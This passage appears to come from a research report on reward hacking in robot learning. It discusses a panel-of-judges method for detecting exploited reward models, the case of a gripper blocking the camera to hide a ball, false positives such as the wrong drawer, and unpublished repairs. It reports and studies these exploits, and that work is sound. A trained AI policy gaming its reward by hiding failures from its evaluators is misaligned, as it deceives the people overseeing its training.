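Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect exploitation without a shared benchmark. Developers would score the first and last versions of a policy with the reward model used in training, and again with a panel of other models. Dividing the panel's gain by the training model's gain gives the share of the improvement that also appears in the panel's scores. If the training model's average score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's rises from 0.3 to 0.45, that share is 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%.

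The proposal works only if the panel makes different mistakes from the training model. RoboReward, Robometer and Wu and colleagues' reward models all start from Qwen3-VL, and the first two both count the wrong drawer as a success. A panel of such models could confirm most of a false gain. A gripper that hides a ball also hides it from every model that receives the same video, so a panel for detecting occlusion would need at least one judge with another view.

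### Short runs or unpublished repairs

Physical cases may be scarce partly because real robots get little training time in which to find a shortcut. Lee and colleagues' runs lasted about 86 full-length attempts, compared with 5,040 for each simulated drawer run. If the initial policy blocks the camera once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that it does so at least once is about 8% in 86 attempts and over 99% in 5,040. Policies that start from demonstrations may block the camera even less often, since a person showing the robot how to grasp a ball has no reason to stop in front of the camera.

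Short training runs don't protect against behaviour that is already common. A robot that blocks the camera in an average of 1 in 20 attempts has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 86 attempts. Liang and colleagues saw RoboReward's false positives misdirect a robot in a run of 10,000 steps. The initial policy already sometimes picked up the wrong object, so the robot didn't need to discover that behaviour during training.

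Supervision probably matters more than the length of the run. Whoever resets the scene sees whether the ball is still on the table, so a physical experiment often includes a crude check of the true outcome, even when the training program doesn't use it. In a simulation with many thousands of attempts, nobody watches most of the attempts. The simulator could provide the same check automatically, but only if someone thinks to compare its record with the reward.

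The other explanation is that researchers do encounter exploits, fix them and leave them out of the paper. Two projects provide direct evidence for part of this. HIL-SERL's instructions include collecting extra examples when the classifier accepts failures, which suggests that this happens often enough to plan for. The repeated retraining in the reward-sketching project suggests the same. Neither account describes the behaviour that made the repair necessary. A robotics paper usually has to show that the finished system works, and describing an exploit that was fixed during training adds little to that argument.

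The two explanations are compatible, since a supervisor who notices an exploit early can also repair it before it becomes a result. The evidence for unpublished repairs is stronger for false positives in general, because researchers say they make such repairs. There is no evidence either way for occlusion in particular. Researchers could settle much of this by publishing the images that a classifier wrongly accepted during training, together with the failure examples they added in response. An arm that had learned to block the camera would be easy to recognise if a second camera had recorded the same moments.
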